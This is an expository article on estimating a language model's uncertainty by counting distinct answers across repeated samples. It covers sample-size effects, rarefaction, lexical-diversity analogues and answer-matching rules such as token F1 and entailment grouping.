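# Counting Distinct Answers Across Repeated Samples as a Measure of a Language Model's Uncertainty

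## What is counted, and why it should reflect uncertainty

To estimate how uncertain a large language model is about a question, one can ask it the same question several times, each time from a fresh start, and count the distinct answers. A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten probably has a settled answer, while one that gives nine different answers is probably guessing. The estimate is useful because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording of a single answer reveals little about whether it is right. A system with this estimate can withhold a doubtful answer, ask for clarification, or pass the question to a person.

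Whoever does the measuring has to choose how many answers to draw and what rule decides that two answers are the same. Take the question "Who discovered penicillin?" and suppose that ten samples come back. A reader sorting them by eye finds four answers:

| Answer | Samples | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming (twice); alexander fleming.; Fleming; Sir Alexander Fleming; Scottish scientist Alexander Fleming | 6 |
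| Howard Florey | Howard Florey; Florey | 2 |
| Ernst Chain | Ernst Chain | 1 |
| Alexander Graham Bell | Alexander Graham Bell | 1 |

Fleming is the expected answer. Florey and Chain are near misses, because they developed penicillin into a drug and shared a Nobel Prize with him, while Bell is known for the telephone. These errors all count the same.

### Sampling and the answer distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*). The software can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding or temperature 0, or it can draw a token at random according to the probabilities. The software adjusts how random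 the draw is by dividing each token's raw score by a temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities. A token twice as likely as another at T = 1 is four times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 1.4 times as likely at T = 2. Each draw also affects the tokens that follow, so drawing "Howard" instead of "Alexander" at the first step leads to a different answer.

At temperature 0 the ten answers would be essentially the same string, so the count would be 1 for every question, easy or hard. At very high temperatures the count would be high even for easy questions, because random variation would hide the model's preferences. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) places the useful range between these extremes and adds that sampling creates no knowledge and only reveals alternatives to which the model already gave appreciable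 probability. In tests for *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5.

Fix the model, the wording of the question and the sampling settings, and every possible answer has a definite probability of coming out. Together these probabilities make up the answer distribution. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define it with a function B that maps each string the model could write to an answer, so that "Fleming" and "Sir Alexander Fleming" land in the same place. The probability of an answer is then a sum over strings:

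P(answer a | question x) = Σ P(string z | x), taken over all z with B(z) = a.

B serves as a matching rule. The sum runs over far too many strings to compute in full, but ten or twenty draws give a rough estimate of the result.

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons not to measure uncertainty by the probability the model assigned to the one string it wrote. Decoding software often cuts off unlikely tokens or penalises length, which changes the real odds of an answer, and the probability of one string leaves out every other way of writing the same answer. Repeated sampling also needs no access to the model's internals, so it works through any commercial interface, a practical advantage that *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) stresses.

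### From spread to ignorance

The link between spread and ignorance comes mostly from training. A model learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. If that text states a fact often and consistently, the model puts nearly all the probability on one continuation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that models seldom err on often-repeated facts such as Einstein's birthday. If the fact was rare or absent, the model has still learned what kind of answer fits, such as a scientist's name or a date, and it spreads the probability over the candidates. It then usually answers anyway, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes to training objectives that reward fluent answers over abstention.

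*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes it. In the paper's example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. Repeated sampling changes only the random draws, so it tests for this kind of error directly. A count of distinct answers cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception, and the paper distinguishes these errors from confabulations.

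Nakkiran and colleagues ask when these frequencies can be treated as probabilities of being right. Their standard is calibration, which means that among questions where the most likely answer has a probability of 70%, that answer should be right 70% of the time. If it were right only 60% of the time, lowering its probability whenever it stood at 70% would make the model better at predicting text. Training searches for improvements of this sort, so a well-trained model should have no easy ones left. This argument requires the model to estimate, in effect, how likely it is to end up at a Fleming-type answer before it has written any of it, because the correction has to be applied from the first token onward. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such corrections. They support the other steps with proofs of weaker statements and with experiments.

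In those experiments, base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Reinforcement-learning instruction tuning, which helps turn a base model into an assistant, broke the calibration, as did chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This makes the argument harder to apply in practice, since most assistants people use have had such tuning and they often reason first. The evidence on chain-of-thought is mixed, however. Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Dist2ill*, sampled many reasoning traces for each of 10,000 problems from eight models. For most of the models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell below ten percentage points with enough samples.

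The model doesn't have to be calibrated for the count to be useful, though. The count only has to be larger, on average, for questions the model gets wrong than for those it gets right, and this can be true even if the model is consistently overconfident.

### The scores

The sample count, N, is the number of answers drawn from the model for one question. Samples that a stated matching rule treats as the same answer form an answer group, and the distinct-answer count, K, is the number of groups. In the penicillin example, N = 10, K = 4 and K/N = 0.4.

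The diversity score is 1 − K/N, which is 0.6 here. Its name is misleading because it measures confidence and falls as the answers become more diverse. It is 0 when all samples differ. When all samples agree, it reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 for ten samples.

The repetition score is the share of samples that match one chosen answer, usually the model's greedy answer. For the same ten samples, the score is 6/10 = 0.6 if the greedy answer is "Alexander Fleming" but 0.2 if it is "Howard Florey". The greedy answer can be the less common one because greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, which does not always produce the most likely answer overall. Xia and colleagues instead describe repetition in terms of the most frequent sampled answer, so "repetition" can refer to different numbers in different papers.

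*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses "uncertainty" for a property of the question, the dispersion of the answers it draws, and "confidence" for a property of one particular answer. By that usage, K measures uncertainty. So does the diversity score with its sign reversed, because the score stays at 0.6 whether the system finally reports Fleming or Bell. A repetition score depends on which answer is reported, and for Bell it would be 0.1.

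K ignores frequencies, so Bell, with one sample, adds as much to it as Fleming, with six. Two other common measures use the same groups but take their frequencies into account. One is the share of the most common answer, which is 0.6 for penicillin (it equals the diversity score here only by coincidence). The other is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. Entropy is 0 when all samples agree and, for a given number of groups, highest when the groups are equal in size. If the groups are formed by meaning, the measure is called semantic entropy. Its discrete form uses only the groups' frequencies, while the original version by Kuhn and colleagues also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled text.

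Some other ways in which ten samples could fall show how the measures come apart (entropy with natural logarithms):

| Frequencies | K | Diversity score | Commonest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 (penicillin) | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.09 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.37 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

K is the same for a model with a clear favourite and three stray answers as for a model with four answers and no favourite. The measures can also rank questions differently. An even split between two answers looks less uncertain than a 7, 1, 1, 1 split by K and entropy, but more uncertain by the share of the most common answer. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty measures for automatic grading, includes a further measure aimed at such ties, the gap between the two largest shares,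 which is zero for an even split.

The number of distinct answers, K, limits how much the samples can agree. If N samples fall into K groups, the largest group can hold at most N − K + 1 samples, because every other group needs at least one. With ten samples, the most common answer can therefore have a share of at most 0.7 when there are four distinct answers, and at most 0.3 when there are eight. Strong agreement is impossible when K is high, and possible but not guaranteed when K is low.

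Researchers judge all these scores by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, commonly using three metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of predictions. C@80 is the largest share of questions that can be included, starting with the most confident answers, while keeping accuracy at or above 80%.

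AUROC and C@80 depend only on how a score ranks the questions, so at a fixed N it makes no difference whether one uses K, K/N or the diversity score. ECE is stricter because it treats a diversity score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of being right, which the formula 1 − K/N does not guarantee.

### Where the measure comes from

Social scientists faced a similar problem with survey answers such as party names, which have no order or distances between them, so a standard deviation can't measure their spread. Wilcox (1967) collected seven indices for such data, including entropy, in *Indices of Qualitative Variation*. He published a version with six in 1973, and Gombin (2018), in *Indices of Qualitative variation*, gives their formulas, all of which use the frequencies of the categories.

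Neither list includes a plain count of categories. A count would also have failed one of the conditions Wilcox set in 1967, that an index's highest and lowest values should not depend on the number of cases. For example, when all samples agree, the diversity score is 0.9 with ten samples and 0.95 with twenty. Cole and colleagues cite the 1973 article for the general idea of such an index. Their repetition score is closely related to that article's variation ratio, the share of cases outside the most common category, but their diversity score is only loosely related to the article's indices.

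Several papers in 2023 counted a language model's distinct answers to measure its uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues grouped ten answers per question by meaning to compute semantic entropy, and reported that the number of groups alone was a reasonable but weaker measure. Lin and colleagues adopted this count, called it NumSet, and noted that it suits models whose token probabilities the user cannot see. Cole and colleagues defined "sampling diversity" as 1 − K/N, where K is the number of distinct answers and N is the number of samples. They drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.5 and treated two answers as the same only if their strings were identical after lowercasing and removing punctuation.

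Researchers still use both the count and the ratio. Li and colleagues include the number of unique answers in their grading benchmark, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) lists the number of semantic sets among its uncertainty methods. Zhao and colleagues report the ratio of unique answers to candidate answers, K/N, but they consider a high value good because they want a model to propose different solutions to a mathematics problem. They interpret a low ratio as a failure to explore.

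Cole and colleagues found that their score worked relatively well in practice, but they warned that it is "heavily dependent on the number of samples", because the number of unique answers does not grow in proportion to the number of samples. They left other rules for matching answers to future work.

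## How the count grows with the number of samples

The warning from Cole and colleagues follows from elementary probability. Each new sample adds one to N, but it adds one to K only if its answer has not appeared before, and new answers become rarer as sampling continues. K/N therefore tends to fall and the diversity score to rise as N grows, even though the model's uncertainty has not changed.

### The expected count

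Suppose that the model gives answer i with probability p_i and that the samples are independent, as they are when each comes from a fresh call with the same settings. One sample misses answer i with probability 1 − p_i, so all N samples miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^N. The answer therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. K is the number of answers that appear at least once, so its expected value is the sum of these probabilities over every answer the model could give:

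E[K] = Σ (1 − (1 − p_i)^N).

The appearances of different answers are not independent, since a sample with the answer "Fleming" can't also have the answer "Florey", but expected values can be added even without independence. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, derive the same formula for balls thrown at random into boxes. They point out that it also applies to counting species in a habitat, different words in an author's works and distinct entries in a database column.

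Subtracting the formula for N samples from the formula for N + 1 gives the expected gain from one more sample:

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^N.

This is also the probability that the next sample brings a new answer. It shrinks with every sample already drawn, so E[K] rises by ever smaller steps, and the average gain per sample, E[K]/N, falls. (In a single run K/N moves unevenly, dropping with each repeated answer and recovering a little with each new one.)

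If a model is split evenly between two answers, its expected count is 1.75 after three samples and almost exactly 2 after ten. Its expected diversity score therefore rises from 0.42 with three samples to 0.80 with ten and 0.90 with twenty, even though the model's uncertainty stays the same.

### How far the count can rise

If a question has finitely many possible answers, K stops growing once they have all appeared. If it has infinitely many, K never stops growing, but Gnedin and colleagues show that it always grows more slowly than N. In their argument, the J most probable answers add at most J to the count, and the rest add at most N times their combined probability, which can be made as small as desired by choosing a large enough J. K/N therefore tends to zero for every answer distribution, and the diversity score tends to 1 for every question, including those on which the model is guessing.

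A model with a length limit can write only finitely many strings, so K must eventually level off. But there are so many possible strings that treating them as infinite is often the better approximation.

How fast K grows depends on the rare answers. The probabilities might fall off as a power law, meaning that the j-th most likely answer has a probability proportional to j^(−1/α) for some α between 0 and 1. In that case K grows in proportion to N^α, a result that Gnedin and colleagues take from the mathematician Samuel Karlin. With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many samples to double the count. At the boundary, α = 0, growth can be as slow as the logarithm of N, as *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes for one standard model. The expected-count formula gives these values for three very different answer distributions:

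| Answer distribution | E[K] at N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely answers | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Each answer half as likely as the one before (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Power law with α = 0.5 (probabilities proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, ...) | 3.9 | 13.3 | 43.2 |

At ten samples, a common choice in this field, the count hardly distinguishes them.

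The number of different words in a text closely follows the power-law pattern, a regularity known as Heaps' law. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, checked it on six collections of English, Spanish and Turkish text, each with more than a billion words. The number of different words grew as a power of the total number of words, with exponents between 0.53 and 0.61, so doubling the amount of text increased the vocabulary by roughly half.

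A model's answers to one question need not behave like words in a book, because the number of possible answers depends on the question. A yes-or-no question has two answers, while a request to name a piece by Beethoven has hundreds. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) consider a case where the r-th most common answer has a probability proportional to 1/r. They calculate that ten samples should miss at least one answer when more than four are possible. This matches the expected-count formula, which gives an average of 0.52 missed answers when four are possible and 1.01 when five are. K is therefore a poor estimate of how many answers the model could give, even when that number is small.

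### Two questions that change places

The dependence on N matters because it differs between questions, so ranking questions by their counts can give a different order when N changes. Suppose question A has four possible answers with a probability of 0.25 each, while question B has one answer with a probability of 0.70 and thirty others with 0.01 each.

| N | E[K], question A | E[K], question B | Expected diversity score, A | Expected diversity score, B |
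|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.05 | 2.47 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 3.87 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 4.00 | 12.85 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

With five samples, question A looks more uncertain. From the tenth sample on, question B does, and by fifty samples the difference is large. Question A's four answers all appear early, and then its count stops growing. Most samples for question B repeat its most common answer, but about three in ten come from the long list of rare answers, and for a long time most of those are new.

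The other measures also give conflicting rankings of these questions. The entropy of the answer distribution is 1.63 nats for B and 1.39 for A (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), so B is more uncertain by entropy. The share of the most common answer is 0.70 for B and 0.25 for A, so A is more uncertain by that measure.

Which ranking is right depends on what the measurement is for. If the model is calibrated, its best answer is right 70% of the time on B and 25% of the time on A, so someone who wants to predict errors has reason to trust it more on B. The count ranks B as the less uncertain question at five samples, but as the more uncertain one at fifty. Taking more samples reduces noise in the count, as it does for most statistical estimates, but it also moves the count towards the total number of possible answers, which is a poor predictor of errors on these two questions.

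*The generalized Simpson's entropy is a measure of biodiversity* describes the expected number of species in a sample of fixed size as Hurlbert's diversity, and notes that larger sizes give more importance to rare species. K estimates the same quantity for answers at a given N. At N = 2 the expected count is 2 − Σ p_i², which depends mainly on the common answers. At N = 50 an answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 39% chance of appearing, and if it appears it counts as much as the most likely answer. The number of samples therefore partly determines what K measures, as well as how precisely K measures it.

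The count also varies from run to run. With five samples per question, an exact calculation shows that A has the higher count 54% of the time, B has it 18% of the time, and they tie otherwise. With ten samples, they tie 27% of the time, and each is about equally likely to have the higher count the rest of the time. The standard deviation of K at ten samples is 0.4 for A but 1.4 for B, because A's count can never exceed four.

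### The scale of the diversity score

K is a whole number from 1 to N, so the diversity score can take only N values. With three samples, the possible scores are 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The maximum, 1 − 1/N, rises to 0.80 with five samples and 0.90 with ten.

This ceiling matters for anyone who reads the score as a probability. If a model answers every question correctly and identically every time, every question scores 0.90 with ten samples while the accuracy is 100%, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.10. With three samples, the error is 0.33. Replacing the score with (N − K)/(N − 1) stretches the scale so that full agreement always scores 1, but the score still depends on N. For the model that is split evenly between two answers, it rises from 0.63 with three samples to 0.89 with ten.

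Having so few possible values also produces ties. With ten samples for each of 1,000 questions, at least 100 questions must share a score, and usually many more will, because many easy questions have K = 1. AUROC is usually calculated by counting a tie between a right answer and a wrong one as half a success, the same as guessing. For C@80, a cut-off has to accept or reject all tied questions together, unless the evaluator breaks the ties by some other rule. Ties can also affect the calibration error as Cole and colleagues compute it, because they sort predictions into ten bins of equal size, and questions with identical scores can land in different bins. Entropy makes finer distinctions on the same data, because ten samples can be divided into 42 combinations of group sizes, and nearly all of these have different entropies.

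A threshold chosen at one sample count has a different meaning at another. Suppose that a system answers only when the diversity score is at least 0.8:

| N | Counts that pass a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 3 | None |
| 5 | K = 1 |
| 10 | K ≤ 2 |
| 20 | K ≤ 4 |
| 50 | K ≤ 10 |

With three samples, the system would never answer. With twenty or more, it would always answer question A, where the model picks evenly among four options, because K can't exceed four. A developer who tunes the threshold with ten samples and then deploys the system with five to save money makes it much stricter without meaning to.

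The repetition score avoids this drift. If the chosen answer comes from a separate greedy run, each sample matches it with a fixed probability, so the expected score equals that probability whether N is 3 or 300. More samples make the estimate more precise. The share of the most common sampled answer and the entropy both shift when N is small. For question A, the largest share among five samples is at least 0.4, because five samples can't fit into four groups without a repeat, although the true share is 0.25. Like K, entropy tends to be too low when computed from a few samples, because some answers are missing. But as N grows, both measures approach their true values for the question, while the diversity score approaches 1 for every question.

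### Rarefaction

Ecologists have dealt with this problem since at least the 1960s, because a survey that catches more animals finds more species. In 1968, Howard Sanders was comparing collections of sea-floor animals and proposed estimating how many species would remain if every collection were reduced to the size of the smallest. He called this rarefaction. According to Gotelli and Colwell (2001), in *Quantifying biodiversity*, his principle was sound but his formula was wrong, and Stuart Hurlbert pointed out the error in 1971.

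The correct formula needs only the frequencies of the groups. Let f_g be the number of samples in answer group g, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The expected number of distinct answers in a random subsample of n of the N samples is

E[K_n] = K − Σ C(N − f_g, n) / C(N, n), with the sum taken over the K groups.

Each fraction is the probability that the subsample misses group g entirely. In the penicillin example, the frequencies are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples. Bell and Chain are each missing from 126 of these subsamples, and Florey is missing from 56. Fleming is never missing, because only four samples name someone else. The expected number of missing answers is (126 + 126 + 56)/252 = 1.22, so the expected count is 4 − 1.22 = 2.78. The diversity score drops from 0.60 at ten samples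 to 0.44 at five, for the same model and question.

Putting the observed shares (0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1) into the expected-count formula instead gives only 2.48 at N = 5. At N = 10 it gives 3.20, although the ten samples contained four answers. The results are too low because this calculation treats the four answers already seen as the only ones possible. Rarefaction does not have this bias. *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction, extrapolation and comparison* (Colwell, Chao and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1977 proof by Smith and Grassle that the rarefied count has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the expected count in a smaller sample.

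Rarefaction also recovers some of the information that K discards. These sets of ten samples all contain four distinct answers, but they separate when reduced to five:

| Frequencies among ten samples | K at N = 10 | Rarefied count at n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 (penicillin) | 4 | 2.78 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 3.39 |

The set in which one answer is much more common than the rest now looks the least uncertain, because a subsample often misses the rare answers. Someone who already has ten samples per question can therefore break many ties in K by subsampling, without drawing more.

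Adjusting for sample size can reverse a conclusion. Colwell and colleagues compare beetles from two sites in Costa Rica. Collectors found 140 species among 976 beetles at a site with young, regrown vegetation, and 112 species among 237 beetles in an old forest. A random subsample of 237 beetles from the regrown site would have an expected 70 species, fewer than the old forest's 112.

Gotelli and Colwell explain that dividing the number of species by the number of animals, the same ratio as K/N, would correct for sample size only if the number of species rose in a straight line with the number of individuals. Colwell and colleagues write that such ratios should "never be relied upon". Two forests with the same growth curve will have different ratios if one survey stopped earlier, and the ratios can also match when the curves differ. Gotelli and Colwell give an example from Panama, where Hubbell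 and colleagues found equal numbers of tree species per stem in forest gaps and under closed canopy, and took this as evidence that the two were equally diverse. Chazdon and colleagues replied that the published figures were compatible with greater diversity in the gaps. Growth curves for the saplings could have settled the dispute, but none had been published.

For language models, this criticism applies only to comparisons between different sample counts, because K/N and K rank questions in the same order when N is fixed. If one experiment used ten samples and another used twenty, a fair comparison requires rarefying the larger set to ten. Rarefaction needs samples that behave like random draws. Animals of the same species tend to live near each other, so Gotelli and Colwell warn that rarefaction overestimates how many species a smaller survey would have found. Separate calls to a model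 have no such clustering, but ten answers listed in a single response would, because each answer influences the next.

Rarefaction leaves the choice of n open, and that choice can change the ranking because growth curves can cross, as they do for questions A and B. A very small n is little use, because every curve starts at one answer for one sample and differences between questions appear only as n grows. Rarefaction also can't predict the count in a sample larger than the one drawn. That requires estimating how many answers haven't been seen yet, which *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) treats as a separate statistical problem.

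### The type-token ratio

Linguists had the same difficulty measuring the richness of a vocabulary. Their basic measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words in a text (types) by the total number of words (tokens). It is K/N with words in place of answers, and it falls as the text gets longer. If vocabulary grows as the text length L to the power β, the ratio falls as L^(β−1). In the English books that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues studied, 2.6 billion words contained about 3.1 million different ones, a ratio of 0.0012, which reflects the amount of text rather than a poor vocabulary.

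Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues also found that, within each large collection, a formula relates entropy to the type-token ratio, because word frequencies follow regular laws. This relationship can fail in short artificial texts, and they give the example of a set of ten-letter strings with the same ratio but different entropies. Answer distributions differ between questions, as they do for questions A and B, so there is no reason to expect one formula to convert K into entropy for every question.

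Some of the linguists' remedies change the formula. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) includes a corrected ratio, proposed by Carroll, that divides the number of different words by the square root of twice the text length. This would remove the effect of length if vocabulary grew exactly as the square root of length, and the measured exponents of 0.53 to 0.61 are close to the 0.5 this requires. The same correction would fail for sampled answers because their counts have no common exponent. For question A, the count stops at four, so dividing it by a number that keeps growing with the number of samples pushes the result towards zero.

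Another remedy is the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), which fixes the type-token ratio, usually at 0.72, and records how many words it takes on average for the text to fall to that level. A richer vocabulary keeps the ratio high for longer. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that simulate patients with depression, computes MTLD forwards and backwards through the text and averages the results. It includes only conversations with at least 100 words from the patient, because the measure is unstable on shorter ones. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) also uses MTLD, noting that Distinct, a popular diversity score for generated text, is a type-token ratio for short word sequences and is likely to have the same problem with length. A minimum of 100 would be harder to meet for samples than for words in a conversation,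 because drawing 100 samples for every question would take a lot of computation.

The remaining methods fix the sample size. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) compares speeches by American presidents using the moving-average type-token ratio, which is the average of the ratios computed inside a window as it slides along the text. The window must be the same length for every text. One of the two versions in the Alzheimer's study sets it to a tenth of the text, so longer texts get longer windows and the result again depends on text length.

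HD-D, an index based on the hypergeometric distribution, uses random subsamples instead of windows. As *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) describes, it calculates the probability that each different word in the text appears in a random draw of 42 words, then adds up these probabilities. The sum is the expected number of different words in a subsample of 42, which is rarefaction with n = 42. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) reports that an older index, vocd-D, is a complicated approximation of the same calculation. HD-D suits a model's answers better than a moving window does, because independent samples have no meaningful order and the formula averages over every possible subsample.

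## How the rule for matching answers changes the count

Fixing the number of samples still leaves open which answers count as the same. The count of four in the penicillin example came from a reader who knew that "Fleming" and "Sir Alexander Fleming" are the same man and that Alexander Graham Bell is someone else. Software needs an explicit rule, and common rules give counts from three to nine on the same ten strings:

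| Matching rule | K | Diversity score | What merges, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw strings | 9 | 0.1 | Only the two identical copies of "Alexander Fleming" |
| Exact match after lowercasing and removing punctuation | 8 | 0.2 | "alexander fleming." joins them |
| Token F1 of at least 0.7 | 7 | 0.3 | "Sir Alexander Fleming" joins |
| Token F1 of at least 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | "Fleming" and "Scottish scientist Alexander Fleming" join, and the two Florey answers merge |
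| Span containment | 4 | 0.6 | Nothing changes |
| Token F1 of at least 0.4 | 3 | 0.7 | "Alexander Graham Bell" joins Fleming |

In the F1 and containment rows, two answers are grouped together whenever a chain of matches connects them. Other grouping procedures give different counts, as explained below. A system that answers only when the diversity score is at least 0.5 would answer under half of these rules and abstain under the rest.

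### Rules that compare words

Exact match removes trivial differences between strings before comparing them, and evaluators disagree about what is trivial. Cole and colleagues lowercase the text and delete punctuation. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a widely used reading-comprehension benchmark, also ignores the articles "a", "an" and "the", and *BOS Summary* (2026) still does the same. Dropping articles makes "the Beatles" match "Beatles", but it also turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". Deleting punctuation can cause similar errors by turning "1.5 million" into "15 million".

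Usually, though, exact match errs by counting one answer as several. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's for the same questions, only 77.0% matched exactly. Most mismatches came from inessential phrases, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". If people who agree on the answer word it differently this often, a model that samples its wording at random will too.

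Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In grading, precision is the share of the predicted answer's words that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If the answers have m and n words and share s of them, then P = s/m and R = s/n, and the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2s/(m + n).

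To count distinct answers, one compares two samples instead of a prediction and a reference, and sets a threshold above which they match. For two pairs from the penicillin example:

- "Alexander Fleming" and "Sir Alexander Fleming" share two words out of 2 + 3, so F1 = (2 × 2)/5 = 0.8.
- "Alexander Fleming" and "Alexander Graham Bell" share one word out of 2 + 3, so F1 = (2 × 1)/5 = 0.4.

Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both answers, s/(m + n − s). For answers that do not repeat a word, it equals F1/(2 − F1), so it ranks pairs in the same order as F1 but gives lower scores to partial matches. At a threshold of 0.7, F1 gives seven distinct answers and Jaccard gives eight, because the pair that scores 0.8 on F1 scores only 0.67 on Jaccard.

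Span containment matches two answers if one appears as a continuous stretch of words inside the other. It matches "Fleming" with "Alexander Fleming" but doesn't match "Alexander Graham Bell" with any other answer in the sample.

All these rules treat words as equally important, so they sometimes match answers that differ in meaning and sometimes separate answers that mean the same thing. Two of the pairs in the table below (the rain and the sea-level range) come from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022).

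| Pair of answers | F1 | Does one contain the other? | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fleming" / "Alexander Fleming" | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| "rain" / "infrequent rain" | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| "York" / "New York" | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| "July 20, 1969" / "July 21, 1969" | 0.67 | No | No |
| "It is safe" / "It is not safe" | 0.86 | No | No |
| "Brazil beat Germany" / "Germany beat Brazil" | 1.00 | No | No |
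| "October 23, 2018" / "23 October 2018" | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| "50–140 cm" / "0.5–1.4 m" | 0.00 | No | Yes |

The first four pairs have the same F1, but only the first pair gives the same answer twice, so no F1 threshold can accept "Fleming" for "Alexander Fleming" and also keep the two dates apart. Lin and colleagues point out that Jaccard overlap ignores word order and cannot capture negation, as the rows on safety and football illustrate. Containment avoids the errors in those two rows only because the shared words do not form an unbroken string, and it would still merge "guilty" with "not guilty".

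The type of question therefore affects which rule is safe. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models the same question 100 times and grouped the answers by string match. In their benchmark, SimpleQA, 32.8% of the answers are dates and 15.3% are numbers. An F1 threshold of 0.5 would count many different guesses at a date as the same answer and make a guessing model look confident. Exact match would keep those guesses apart, but it would also count one date written in two formats as two answers.

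### Rules that compare meanings

Entailment grouping matches answers by implication instead of shared words. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer, because an answer like "Paris" makes a claim only when read with a question like "What is the capital of France?" They then join two of these question-and-answer texts and give them to a small language-inference model, which classifies the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They run the model again with the order swapped, and the answers match only if the result is entailment both times.

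Lin and colleagues use a looser test, under which two answers match if the entailment model gives entailment a higher probability than contradiction in both directions. Suppose the model gives entailment 0.3, neutral 0.6 and contradiction 0.1 each way. Kuhn and colleagues' test keeps the answers apart because neutral is the most likely class, while the looser test merges them. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) use the looser test for their "number of semantic sets" in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. Two papers can therefore report different numbers of semantic sets for the same samples.

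Mutual entailment is also stricter than what people usually mean by "the same answer". "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin" does not imply that a Scottish scientist discovered it, so a strictly logical judge would split the Fleming group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reports that a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Entailment grouping separated the two, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers were compatible. Containment would have merged them. The better result depends on whether the person asking wanted a year or a day.

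Differences in phrasing can also split answers with the same meaning into separate groups. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested language-inference models on sets of 1,000 answer pairs, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means the same. Pairs of a short correct answer, such as "It is Paris.", and a much longer one, such as "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", averaged only 0.29, and pairs of a full sentence and a bare name averaged 0.27. The method is meant to ignore such differences in form, so adding the question does not fully solve the problem that Kuhn and colleagues describe.

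Refusals can also distort the count. In an audit of entailment grouping, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that most errors came from putting differently worded admissions of ignorance in separate groups. A model that says it doesn't know in ten different ways could get K = 10 and a diversity score of 0. The low confidence is appropriate, but it comes from the varied wording. If the same model always refused in the same words, its score would be 0.9.

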